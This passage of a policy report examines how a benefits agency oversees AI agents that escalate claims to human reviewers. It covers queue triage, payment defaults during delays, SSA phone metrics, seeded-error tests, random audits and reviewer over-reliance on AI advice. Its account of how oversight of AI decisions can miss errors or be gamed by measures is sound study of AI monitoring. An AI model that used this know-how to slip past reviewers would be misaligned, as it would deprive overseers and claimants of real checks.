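The table compares what the office could do. It counts problem cases that reviewers open, whether or not they recognise the problem.

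| Response | Problem cases opened each week | Who waits |
|---|---|---|
| Take cases in order of arrival | 93 | Everyone whose case the agents escalate, for longer each week |
| Raise the threshold to the high setting | 120 | Almost nobody, but 60 more problem cases a week never reach staff |
| Open the highest-scoring cases first | 144 | People with lower scores, possibly for ever |
| Hire five more reviewers | 180 | People already in the queue |
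| Slow the agents down | 93 | Everyone who applies |

Opening the highest-scoring cases first works better here than raising the threshold, because reviewers start with the same 218 cases and then have time for 382 of the others, which include about 24 more problem cases. But the score measures how likely an error is, not how urgent the case is. An error that is very likely but costs the claimant £5 a week can wait longer than a less likely one that would get her evicted on Friday. To rank by urgency, the office needs an agent to have recorded when the harm would happen.

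Ranking cases does not shrink the backlog. Each week 560 cases still go unopened, and about 36 of them are problem cases. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) describes two ways that British bodies ration their attention. The Information Commissioner's Office ranks complaints about freedom of information requests partly by public benefit. The British Academy, which funds research, chooses partly at random among applications that score above a cutoff. A benefits office could open the most urgent cases first and use the remaining time for cases drawn at random from the rest, which would at least give everyone near the bottom some chance of a review.

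Hiring reviewers helps everybody, but the office would need more of them than the table indicates. Ten reviewers can keep up with new cases and clear 40 old ones a week, so they would need 140 weeks to clear a backlog of 5,600, while twelve reviewers would need 20 weeks.

British tribunals show how a fairly small shortage of capacity can cause a backlog to build up. According to the Institute for Fiscal Studies analysis *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?*, about 13% more capacity would have stopped the backlog of social security appeals from growing between 2021–22 and 2024–25. By early 2026, an appeal took 35 weeks on average.

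Slowing the agents is the most cautious response and affects the most people. Holding escalations to 600 a week would mean processing only about 5,200 of the 10,000 claims that arrive. The other 4,800 or so would wait, although the agents would have settled nearly nine in ten of them straight away. Slowing the agents might be right if the agency had just found a serious fault. Otherwise, the agency would do better to pause only low-priority work, as Reid and colleagues suggest.

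### When nobody answers

While an escalated case waits in the queue, the agency must still decide whether to pay the claimant. It can let the agents' decision stand, continue an existing payment, or hold the case until a person has reviewed it.

If the agents' decision stands while a case awaits review, most claimants get the right outcome without waiting, because 980 of the 1,160 cases escalated at the low threshold contain no error. But a claimant whom the agents have wrongly refused is no better off than if they had never escalated her case. The agency also saves money while her case is unopened, so it has little reason to hurry. If the agents have paid someone too much, the public bears the loss at first, and the claimant may have to repay it later.

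People who appeal against a British benefits decision are in much the same position, since they wait for money that the tribunal may award them. In 2025–26, 65% of appeals over personal independence payment (PIP), a disability benefit, succeeded, so many people with good claims waited months. The IFS points out that delay can lead others to give up. The share of all refusals that were wrong may be lower than 65%, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

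Continuing the payment protects people who already have an award. Suppose the agents propose cutting a man's rent support by £40 a week because his income has risen. If the cut is correct but a reviewer takes nine weeks to confirm it, the agency will have overpaid him by £360. If the agency then recovers the money, its own delay has put him in debt. To protect him fully, it would have to write off overpayments caused by the delay.

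Holding the case is hardest on new applicants. Someone entitled to £150 a week who waits nine weeks could fall £1,350 behind on rent, and more than four in five of the people delayed this way would have valid claims. Holding makes more sense when the agency would struggle to get the money back, for example if someone has just changed the bank details on a claim and the agents suspect fraud.

An agency could therefore use different defaults for different decisions. It could continue existing awards, hold suspicious payments and pay new applicants part of the expected award in advance. Each would still leave some people with the wrong amount, but fewer would go without money entirely.

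The worst default for the person waiting may be to delete the request. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) does this with phone callbacks, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025). If a caller accepts a callback and staff haven't rung by the end of the day, the agency cancels the request rather than adding it to the next day's queue, so the caller has to start again.

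### Waiting for Social Security

The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays retirement and disability benefits, runs a national phone line that uses automation for many calls and passes others to staff. The line provides useful evidence about the staff behind an automated system and about how an agency measures delay. It differs from a queue of cases escalated by AI agents because callers ask for a person themselves and can hang up, while a benefits claimant may not know that her case is waiting.

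Foster's *Social Security had about 25 million abandoned calls*, an article produced with AI assistance, describes the inspector general's November 2026 report on the agency's main challenges. About 25 million calls ended without service in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), a figure that also appears in the inspector general's December 2025 audit of the phone line. It includes calls where the person hung up, callbacks that the person missed or staff never made, and calls that met a busy message. The agency served 68 million callers that year, so more than a quarter of calls may have ended without service, although a person who tried five times could be counted five times.

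The average waits leave out everyone who gave up, and they count anyone who accepts a callback when first offered one as having waited zero minutes. The audit's other figures are more complete.

| | October 2024 | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's average speed of answer | 13 minutes | 30 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Average hold for callers who didn't choose a callback | 51 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes | 19 minutes |
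| Average wait for a callback | 1 hour 49 minutes | 2 hours 32 minutes | 1 hour 2 minutes |
| Calls abandoned in the queue | 1.6 million | 3.4 million | 0.9 million |

A rough calculation combines time on hold with time spent waiting for a callback. If callback waits count as zero, September's 7-minute average implies that about 37% of callers who reached staff had held for 19 minutes. Including the callback times of the other 63% raises the average to about 46 minutes. The same method gives 2 hours 16 minutes for January. Common Dreams' *Now We Know Why Trump Fired the Inspector General at Social Security* relays a *Washington Post* report that an unpublished draft of the audit gave a "total wait time" of 46 minutes to over two hours. According to the *Post*, that figure disappeared from the draft after the agency reviewed it.

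Waiting an hour for a callback is less unpleasant than spending an hour on hold, so the agency has some reason to treat the two waits separately. The auditors also found that the agency's published figures were accurate under its own definitions, and they agreed that service had improved. Commissioner Frank Bisignano said at a congressional hearing in June 2026 that every industry measured phone service the same way, according to Federal News Network.

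The agency's figures for fiscal year 2026 are better still. Its average speed of answer was 5.6 minutes, compared with 28 minutes two years earlier, according to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026). The agency also claims that no callers got a busy message in the last six months of the year and that automation handled 40% of calls. The 25 million failed calls were in the previous year, so they don't contradict these figures.

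It is harder to know whether automation solved those callers' problems. In 2025, 87% of people who answered a survey after their call said staff had resolved their issue on first contact, but callers who dealt only with automation couldn't take that survey. NCPSSM, which campaigns to protect Social Security and Medicare, describes callers who struggled to get past AI bots and reach a person.

### Where the extra phone staff came from

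The SSA shortened its phone queue partly by moving people from other work. It had 48,530 full-time permanent employees on 30 September 2026, about 2,300 fewer than a year before, according to Foster. During that year it reassigned nearly 2,600 employees to support the phone line. Since July 2025, about 1,000 field office staff have also been available to answer calls each day.

When those field staff first joined just over 4,000 phone staff, the average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July. Staffing rose by about a quarter and the delay fell by 44%, which is the kind of result to expect when a queue is running near full capacity. But demand may also have changed between the two months.

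Field staff don't do their usual jobs on the days they answer phones, and the inspector general hasn't audited what happens to that work. Jessica LaPointe, president of the union council that represents field office workers, told Government Executive (2025) that the agency was "robbing Peter to pay Paul". There is no sign of harm in the agency's own figures. Bisignano told Congress that average waits in field offices had fallen from 30 minutes to 21, according to The Daily Upside's *Has Customer Service Actually Improved at the Social Security Administration?*, and the agency reports that its backlog of initial disability claims fell by 23% between fiscal years 2024 and 2026. Kathleen Romig of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank, worries that Bisignano chose his numbers selectively. The state offices that decide disability claims lost 10.4% of their examiners in fiscal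 year 2026, before counting new recruits.

Answering sooner may also lower the quality of the answers. At the June hearing, Representative Don Beyer said that reassigned staff reportedly got three hours of training, while earlier staff had apparently received months. Martin O'Malley, a former commissioner, told Federal News Network that under his leadership the agency had prioritised resolving each problem on the first call.

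A benefits office could easily repeat the SSA's measurement problem. If its reviewers open urgent cases within an hour and never reach the rest, the average wait for completed reviews will be under an hour, even if thousands of cases remain unopened. The office should therefore also publish the age of its unopened cases and the number that lapsed or reached their default without a review.

### Demand from citizens' own AI agents

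Public bodies may also face more work because claimants can use AI. In Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*, Tom Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, argues that many services stay affordable only because applying is tedious enough to put people off. He asked an AI agent whether his council tax band was fair, and it quickly reported that his band was higher than his neighbours'. He thinks it would also have researched, written and submitted an appeal for about 12p if he had let it.

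Loosemore also writes that benefit appeals have risen by over 60% since the first AI tools for benefits appeared in 2022. He takes this figure from a dashboard by Chris Schmitz, a doctoral student in Berlin who coined the term "agentic flooding" for such surges. Schmitz's own research is much more cautious. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 surges in demand that officials or reputable outside sources had attributed to AI, but makes no causal or quantitative claims. Some of the surges began before ChatGPT existed. In 87% of the cases, people used AI to write text and did the rest themselves. The researchers found no clear evidence yet of agents using government websites on their own.

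The British data give little support to the idea that AI caused a 60% rise. PIP accounts for about two-thirds of social security appeals, and according to the IFS, PIP appeals fell from about 95,000 in 2019–20 to 87,000 in 2025–26, although applications rose by 9%. The share of refused claimants who asked for the internal review required before an appeal fell from just over 40% to just over 30%. Among those whom the review also turned down, the share who appealed fell from 52% to 44%. If AI had made it easier to challenge a refusal, we would expect a larger share of refused claimants to challenge theirs.

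Measuring from 2022 probably explains part of the difference. New cases fell from about 379,000 in 2019–20 to 266,000 in 2020–21 and had recovered only to 298,000 by 2022–23 (Ministry of Justice, 2024), though these figures seem to cover all tribunals and not only benefits. A rise from such a low point includes some return to normal. The government had also introduced an online service for benefit appeals, which makes them easier to lodge even without help from AI.

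More recently, new social security appeals were 12% higher in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, and 55% higher in April to June 2026 than in the same months of 2025, according to *Tribunal statistics quarterly April to June 2026* and its predecessor for October to December 2025. Loosemore dates the arrival of AI agents to the end of 2025, so they may have contributed to the rise, but so may an increase in refusals or a change in benefits policy. To distinguish between these causes, researchers could track the share of refused claimants who appeal each month and ask a sample of those who appeal how they prepared their case.

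Higher demand and fewer completed appeals have both added to the backlog. *Tribunal statistics quarterly January to March 2026* shows that new social security appeals rose by 10% in the 2025–26 financial year, while the number the tribunal completed fell by 14%.

If AI does add to the work of a benefits office, longer files may matter as much as extra claims. Schmitz and colleagues classed 90% of their cases as involving more complex requests and 60% as involving more requests. Some letters to German social courts ran to over 4,000 pages. If longer documents raised the average review from 15 minutes to 18, a reviewer could handle 100 cases a week instead of 120. With 96 cases still arriving each week, her average time to completion would rise from 1.25 hours to 7.5.

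Governments responded to 21 of the 84 surges by introducing AI tools. This could shift the delay to the reviewers. If the invented service received 20% more claims and its agents processed them all, the low threshold would send staff another 232 cases a week, enough work for two more people. In response to another 14 surges, governments made applying harder, such as by charging fees or limiting access. These measures are quick to introduce, and Schmitz and colleagues expect them to work, but the burden is greatest for people who are poor or less comfortable with technology. Many places also prohibit fees for welfare applications. The researchers prefer structured forms and digital identity checks, which can limit repeat claims and save staff time, but an agency would need to build them before a surge.

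## Whether better-designed review catches more

A short queue protects claimants only if reviewers notice what is wrong in the cases they open. An agency can try to help them by planting known errors, changing what appears on their screens, cutting the number of alerts or adding a second reviewer. There is fairly good evidence that planted errors can measure how well people check. The evidence that any of these methods helps reviewers catch more errors is weaker, and hardly any of it comes from benefits offices.

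### Planting known errors in the queue

A seeded case contains an error that the agency added on purpose, so if a reviewer approves the case, the agency knows at once that she missed the error. In the rent office, a manager might take a claim, replace the current income figure with an old one and add the claim to the day's queue.

Airports do this with *threat image projection*. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button and immediately sees whether the software added the item. If it did, she examines the bag again without the added image, so the test doesn't replace the real check. A benefits office would need a similar step to make sure a seeded claim never leads to a wrong payment or refusal.

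*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one airport over four years. About 2.9% of the bags contained a fictional threat. The study compared the screeners' scores with the results of almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of those items on average. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on fictional threats had nearly 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a detection rate of 79% to about 85%.

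So how well people find planted errors can predict how well they find real ones, at least for objects in bags. However, as scores rose, they became less useful for telling screeners apart. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners and not from chance. In the first half-year, 93 images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, a common minimum. By the last half-year it took 189 images, because most screeners were scoring close to the maximum. They may have become better at the job or learned to recognise the stored images. Buser and colleagues suggest replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

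Some images also look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 83 screeners images from a large European airport. In about one image in six, the threat was at an odd angle to everything around it, which made it easier to spot. The researchers estimate that without this clue, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. This distortion is small, but seeded paperwork might be easier to recognise because, for example, an invented claimant would have no record of phone calls or past letters. Planting the error in a real claim would avoid this, provided someone corrected it before the agency acted on the claim.

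### How many seeded cases are enough

If reviewers' true catch rate is $p$ and the agency plants $n$ cases, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If reviewers catch half the errors, it takes about 100 seeded cases to estimate their catch rate to within 10 percentage points. The margin of error is widest at that rate. If they catch 80%, the same 100 cases give a margin of about 8 points.

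Suppose 3% of the cases in the invented service's queue are seeded. At the low threshold, ten reviewers would together see 100 seeded cases in about three weeks and spend 25 hours on them. But each reviewer would see only three or four a week, so measuring one person's catch rate to the same precision would take more than half a year. The office can therefore measure its overall performance with fairly little reviewer time, but it should be much slower to reward or discipline individuals.

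Someone also has to keep the test results. In 2016, GAO, the US Congress's audit office, told the Transportation Security Administration to make sure airports submitted complete results from their threat image tests. According to HSToday, a trade publication, the airports' reporting had been incomplete in every year the auditors examined, from 2009 to 2014, partly because of incompatible software. GAO now lists the recommendation as implemented.

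### Experts who checked an AI's scores

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), a study of teaching videos, is a closer parallel to reviewing an agent's recommendation. Twelve experts scored 12 videos for qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, and rated how far they agreed with each. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but didn't tell them that errors had been planted.

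The experts disagreed with the 26 planted errors 44% of the time. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. They also disagreed with 10% of the AI scores that were roughly right.

Judging teaching quality is partly subjective, and the experts' own scores often differed, so reviewers might do better at checking a fact such as the date on a payslip. Still, these people missed more than half the errors despite having time, expertise and an explicit warning. If reviewers at the low threshold performed like this, they would catch 79 of the 180 problem cases each week and wrongly dispute 98 of the 980 sound decisions. Because false alarms matter too, an agency should seed some sound cases as well as faulty ones. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

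### Do planted errors make people more careful?

Airports also use fictional threats to keep screeners alert, since the threats make targets less rare and give regular feedback. The research on this is rather discouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including forcing them to slow down. The only one that worked was mixing in short bursts of searches with many targets and feedback, and it also caused more false alarms. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, reports that short bursts of fictional threats work as well as scattering them at random, but doubts that the images look real enough to change people's sense of how common threats are.

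In the rent office, a burst might be ten practice claims on a Monday morning, half of them faulty, with the answers given afterwards. This would take each reviewer two and a half hours. It would probably do little for people who work on escalated claims, because they already see problem cases fairly often. The auditor who reads settled claims has more to gain, because problems are rare there.

Seeding common errors doesn't show how reviewers would handle very rare ones. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* examined millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport screening and found that players were very poor at detecting items that almost never appeared. A reviewer who catches every seeded income error might still miss a forged tenancy agreement if she has seen only one in her career.

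### Random checks of settled cases

An agency can test its reviewers by seeding their queue with cases it has chosen. This doesn't test the agents, because the seeded cases bypass their decision to escalate. To test the agents, the agency has to check claims they settled without escalating.

At the high threshold, the agents miss 80 problem cases among the 9,782 they settle each week, or 0.82%. The chance that a random sample of $n$ settled cases contains none of them is about $(1-0.0082)^n$, so the agency would have to check about 365 cases, which takes 91 hours, for a 95% chance of including at least one.

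That sample would contain three missed cases on average, enough to show that the agents miss some cases but not how many. Finding three in 365 is compatible with anything from about 17 to 230 missed cases a week. To estimate the number to within 25%, auditors would have to check around 7,500 cases, which would take nearly 1,900 hours.

Targeting greatly reduces the number of checks needed to find a missed case. In the invented service, 60 of the 80 missed cases are among the 942 claims that score between the low and high thresholds. A sample of 46 of these claims would have a 95% chance of including a missed case. The other 20 are scattered among 8,840 low-scoring claims, where the same chance would require more than 1,300 checks. The agency also needs random checks that cover the low-scoring claims, because that is where it would find faults the score doesn't reflect. Abou Mrad and colleagues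 recommend analysing targeted samples separately. If the agency simply pooled them with the random samples, it would overestimate how often its agents fail.

An agency can spread the checks over several months only if the agents stay the same. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that a supplier's update to the underlying model can create a new version even when the product's name doesn't change. The agency would then need to start a new sample. In the meantime, it could run the updated agents on a fixed set of old claims with known answers, which would quickly reveal any large change.

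The auditors will miss some errors themselves, but the agency can estimate how many by planting known errors among the cases they check. Suppose the auditors find 56 missed cases in a week's settled claims and catch 70% of the planted errors. Dividing 56 by 0.7 gives an estimate of 80 missed cases in total. The correction works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones.

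### Taking reviewers to the evidence

A better display might help reviewers without adding to their work. The best test comes from debt cases in Los Angeles, where a creditor can ask the court for a *default judgment* if the person it is suing doesn't respond. Court staff spend about four minutes checking each request against more than a dozen legal requirements.

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) examined 92 randomly chosen requests for default judgment. The court had granted all of them, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment altogether, such as a claim made too late.

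The researchers built a tool that uses a language model to check seven requirements. For each, it recommends an answer and links to the passage in the court papers that supports it. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the tool, allowing up to ten minutes a case. Students with the tool judged 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements correctly. They also spent 25.9% less time on each requirement, which saved about 13 seconds per requirement, or a minute and a half per case.

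The table shows the five requirements for which the cases contained defects. The last two columns give the number of defects that students found.

| Requirement | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | AI alone | Defects found without AI | Defects found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 78% | 88% | 87% | 29 of 32 | 31 of 32 |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% | 13 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
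| Request matches original complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Balance of the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% | 11 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

In total, the students found 67 of 89 defects (75%) without the tool and 75 (84%) with it. Six of the eight extra defects came from one requirement, and a difference of this size could be due to chance. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from fewer wrong rejections, which fell from roughly 130 to 70 on these five requirements.

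The reviewers compare less favorably with the AI alone. Students who used the tool were at most three points more accurate than its recommendations, and on one requirement they were less accurate. They corrected most of its mistakes, but they also accepted some that unaided students avoided.

Time and a checklist may have mattered more than the AI. Students without the tool found the serious defect in 8 of the 11 reviews that had one, compared with 9 of 11 for students who had the tool. The court had rejected none of its six. Unlike the court's staff, both groups of students had an explicit list of requirements and up to ten minutes. They also knew they were taking part in a study, so the comparison with the court isn't controlled. But an agency that can't yet afford an AI assistant could first try giving reviewers a checklist and a few more minutes.

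Worledge and colleagues also describe an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues with 206 law students. Highlighting the important passages in legal complaints cut the time students took by 30% without a measurable loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. This suggests that a rent officer would benefit more from a link to the right line of a payslip than from a paragraph about it. But if the agents used an old income figure, the link would take her to a genuine payslip showing that figure, and she would still have to notice the date.

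The students used the tool for one session, so the trial can't show whether they would have kept checking its sources after several months. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court.

### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

Another approach is to hide the agents' recommendation until the reviewer has reached her own decision. This should make a wrong recommendation less likely to sway her. Dong and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, who found that designs that make people think before accepting an AI's advice can reduce over-reliance on it.

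The teaching-video experts all scored the videos before seeing the AI's scores, and the planted errors seldom misled them. They revised only 21% of their scores after seeing a planted error, and 17% of those revisions moved towards the false score, or about 11 of 312 scores. When the AI was roughly right, they revised slightly fewer of their scores, 17%, so deciding first may also stop people from using good advice. The study had no comparison group that saw the AI's scores first, so it can't show how much scoring first protected the experts from the errors.

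This method also loses time that AI assistance saves. If the 26% saving in the court trial applied to a 15-minute review, a reviewer could handle about 160 claims a week instead of 120. She would lose most of that gain if she had to work through every claim unaided first. An agency could ask for a first decision only on proposed refusals, and let reviewers see the evidence but not the recommendation. Nobody seems to have tested this combination, but the findings on each part make it worth trying.

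### Fewer alerts

Industrial control rooms had to deal with excessive alarms long before AI agents existed. On older panels, every alarm needed its own space and wiring, so engineers often had to remove one to add another. Once computers made adding an alarm almost no work, engineers began to set them for nearly everything, and they tended to add another alarm after each mistake in the plant. A benefits agency could easily do the same with escalation rules, adding one after every complaint by writing another sentence in an agent's instructions.

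Under the engineering guidelines that followed, engineers rank each alarm by how serious the consequences would be and how quickly the operator must act, and they give only a few the top rank. A typical target for normal operation is an average of no more than about one alarm every ten minutes. If operators regularly receive more, engineers are supposed to remove or redesign alarms instead of expecting them to concentrate harder.

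In a benefits office, a wrongful refusal that could lead to an eviction this week would go in the top tier, while a misspelt street name might not need a flag. The office could also combine alerts, so that when three agents flag the same missing payslip, the reviewer sees one flag. Unlike raising the threshold, this would still send the same claims to staff. Clinicians in the New York study accepted fewer reminders when they received more of them per patient, so fewer flags per claim might help, although the study didn't test a reduction.

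Removing a whole type of escalation is riskier. Suppose one rule produces 300 of the 1,160 weekly escalations at the low threshold, and only six of those 300 are problem cases. Dropping the rule would save 75 hours of review a week. Reviewers who used to catch 80% of 180 problem cases would now have to catch 83% of the remaining 174 to stop as many. They might well manage that with more time for each claim, but the agency would have to check.

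Good evidence on whether reviewers miss fewer problems after a redesign is hard to find. At the children's hospital that removed irrelevant alerts, pharmacists' override rate fell, but that rate doesn't measure how many dangerous prescriptions they missed. A benefits agency could run a better test by keeping the old rule running in the background for a few months. Reviewers wouldn't see its alerts, but auditors would examine a sample of the claims it would have escalated. The agency would also compare reviewers' catch rate on seeded cases before and after the change.

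### Rotation, second reviewers and reserved cases

CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study of airport screeners whose detection rate, when workload was high, had dropped by 2% after ten minutes and then fell faster as the shift went on. Breaks can restore performance in tasks that demand constant attention, and the screeners in the four-year airport study usually changed position about every 20 minutes.

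The airport evidence doesn't show how often caseworkers should switch tasks, and after 20 minutes a caseworker has barely finished one claim. Rotating staff between escalated claims and other work a few times a day would be cheap to try.

Adding a second reviewer helps less when the second reading takes time from the first. If two people each catch 80% of problems and make their mistakes independently, together they catch 96%. But ten reviewers at the low threshold have about 15 minutes for each claim, or just under 8 minutes per reading if two people read each one. If catch rates fall in a straight line as reviews get shorter, as assumed earlier, each reader would catch about 56% of problems. Together they would catch about 80%, the same as one unhurried reviewer, or less if they tended to miss the same errors, as people do when the file itself is misleading.

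The research on second readers is mixed and comes from visual search. In experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, having two people search together was one of the remedies that failed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images with known answers did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. This is a reason not to expect seeded cases to replace a second reader, but it doesn't show that a second reader is worthwhile in casework. The arithmetic suggests keeping second readings for a small group of serious decisions, such as refusals that could lead to someone losing their home, and having the two reviewers decide separately.

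Reserving some ordinary claims for staff is meant to preserve their skills, but no trial seems to have tested this in casework. An agency that already needs to check a random sample of settled claims could give staff this practice through those checks, with little extra work. Ten reviewers who each took 12 of these claims a week would complete a sample of 365 in just over three weeks.

### What a service should publish

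Five measures would cover most of what the public needs to know about oversight by exception, but each can mislead when it appears alone.

| Measure | What it helps to show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on seeded cases | Whether reviewers notice errors | Reviewers may recognise the planted cases, or reject nearly everything |
| Missed cases in random samples | Whether agents escalate what they should | A small sample may contain none by chance, and auditors may overlook some |
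| Age of the queue | Whether people wait too long | Reviewers can clear a queue quickly by approving everything |
| Time spent per case | Whether reviewers have time to read the file | A file can stay open while nobody reads it, and better tools can make careful review faster |
| Override rate | How often reviewers change the agents' decision | A low rate may mean good agents or inattentive reviewers |

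Time per case is hard to interpret. The students in the court trial worked faster and more accurately with the tool, but a manager who saw only the drop in time might have concluded that they had become careless.

A change of threshold can distort several measures at once. If the invented service kept its ten reviewers but moved from the low threshold to the high one, the queue would shrink and reviewers would have more time for each claim. If they caught 80% of problem cases and left sound decisions alone, their override rate would rise from 12% to 44%, which might look like closer scrutiny. Their catch rate on seeded cases would probably hold steady or improve. But the number of missed cases would rise from 20 to 80 a week, and this could be seen only in the random sample. The expected number in a sample of 365 would rise only from about one to three, which is easy to mistake for chance.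 The service should therefore publish the size of each sample, the running total over several months, and the date of every change to the threshold.
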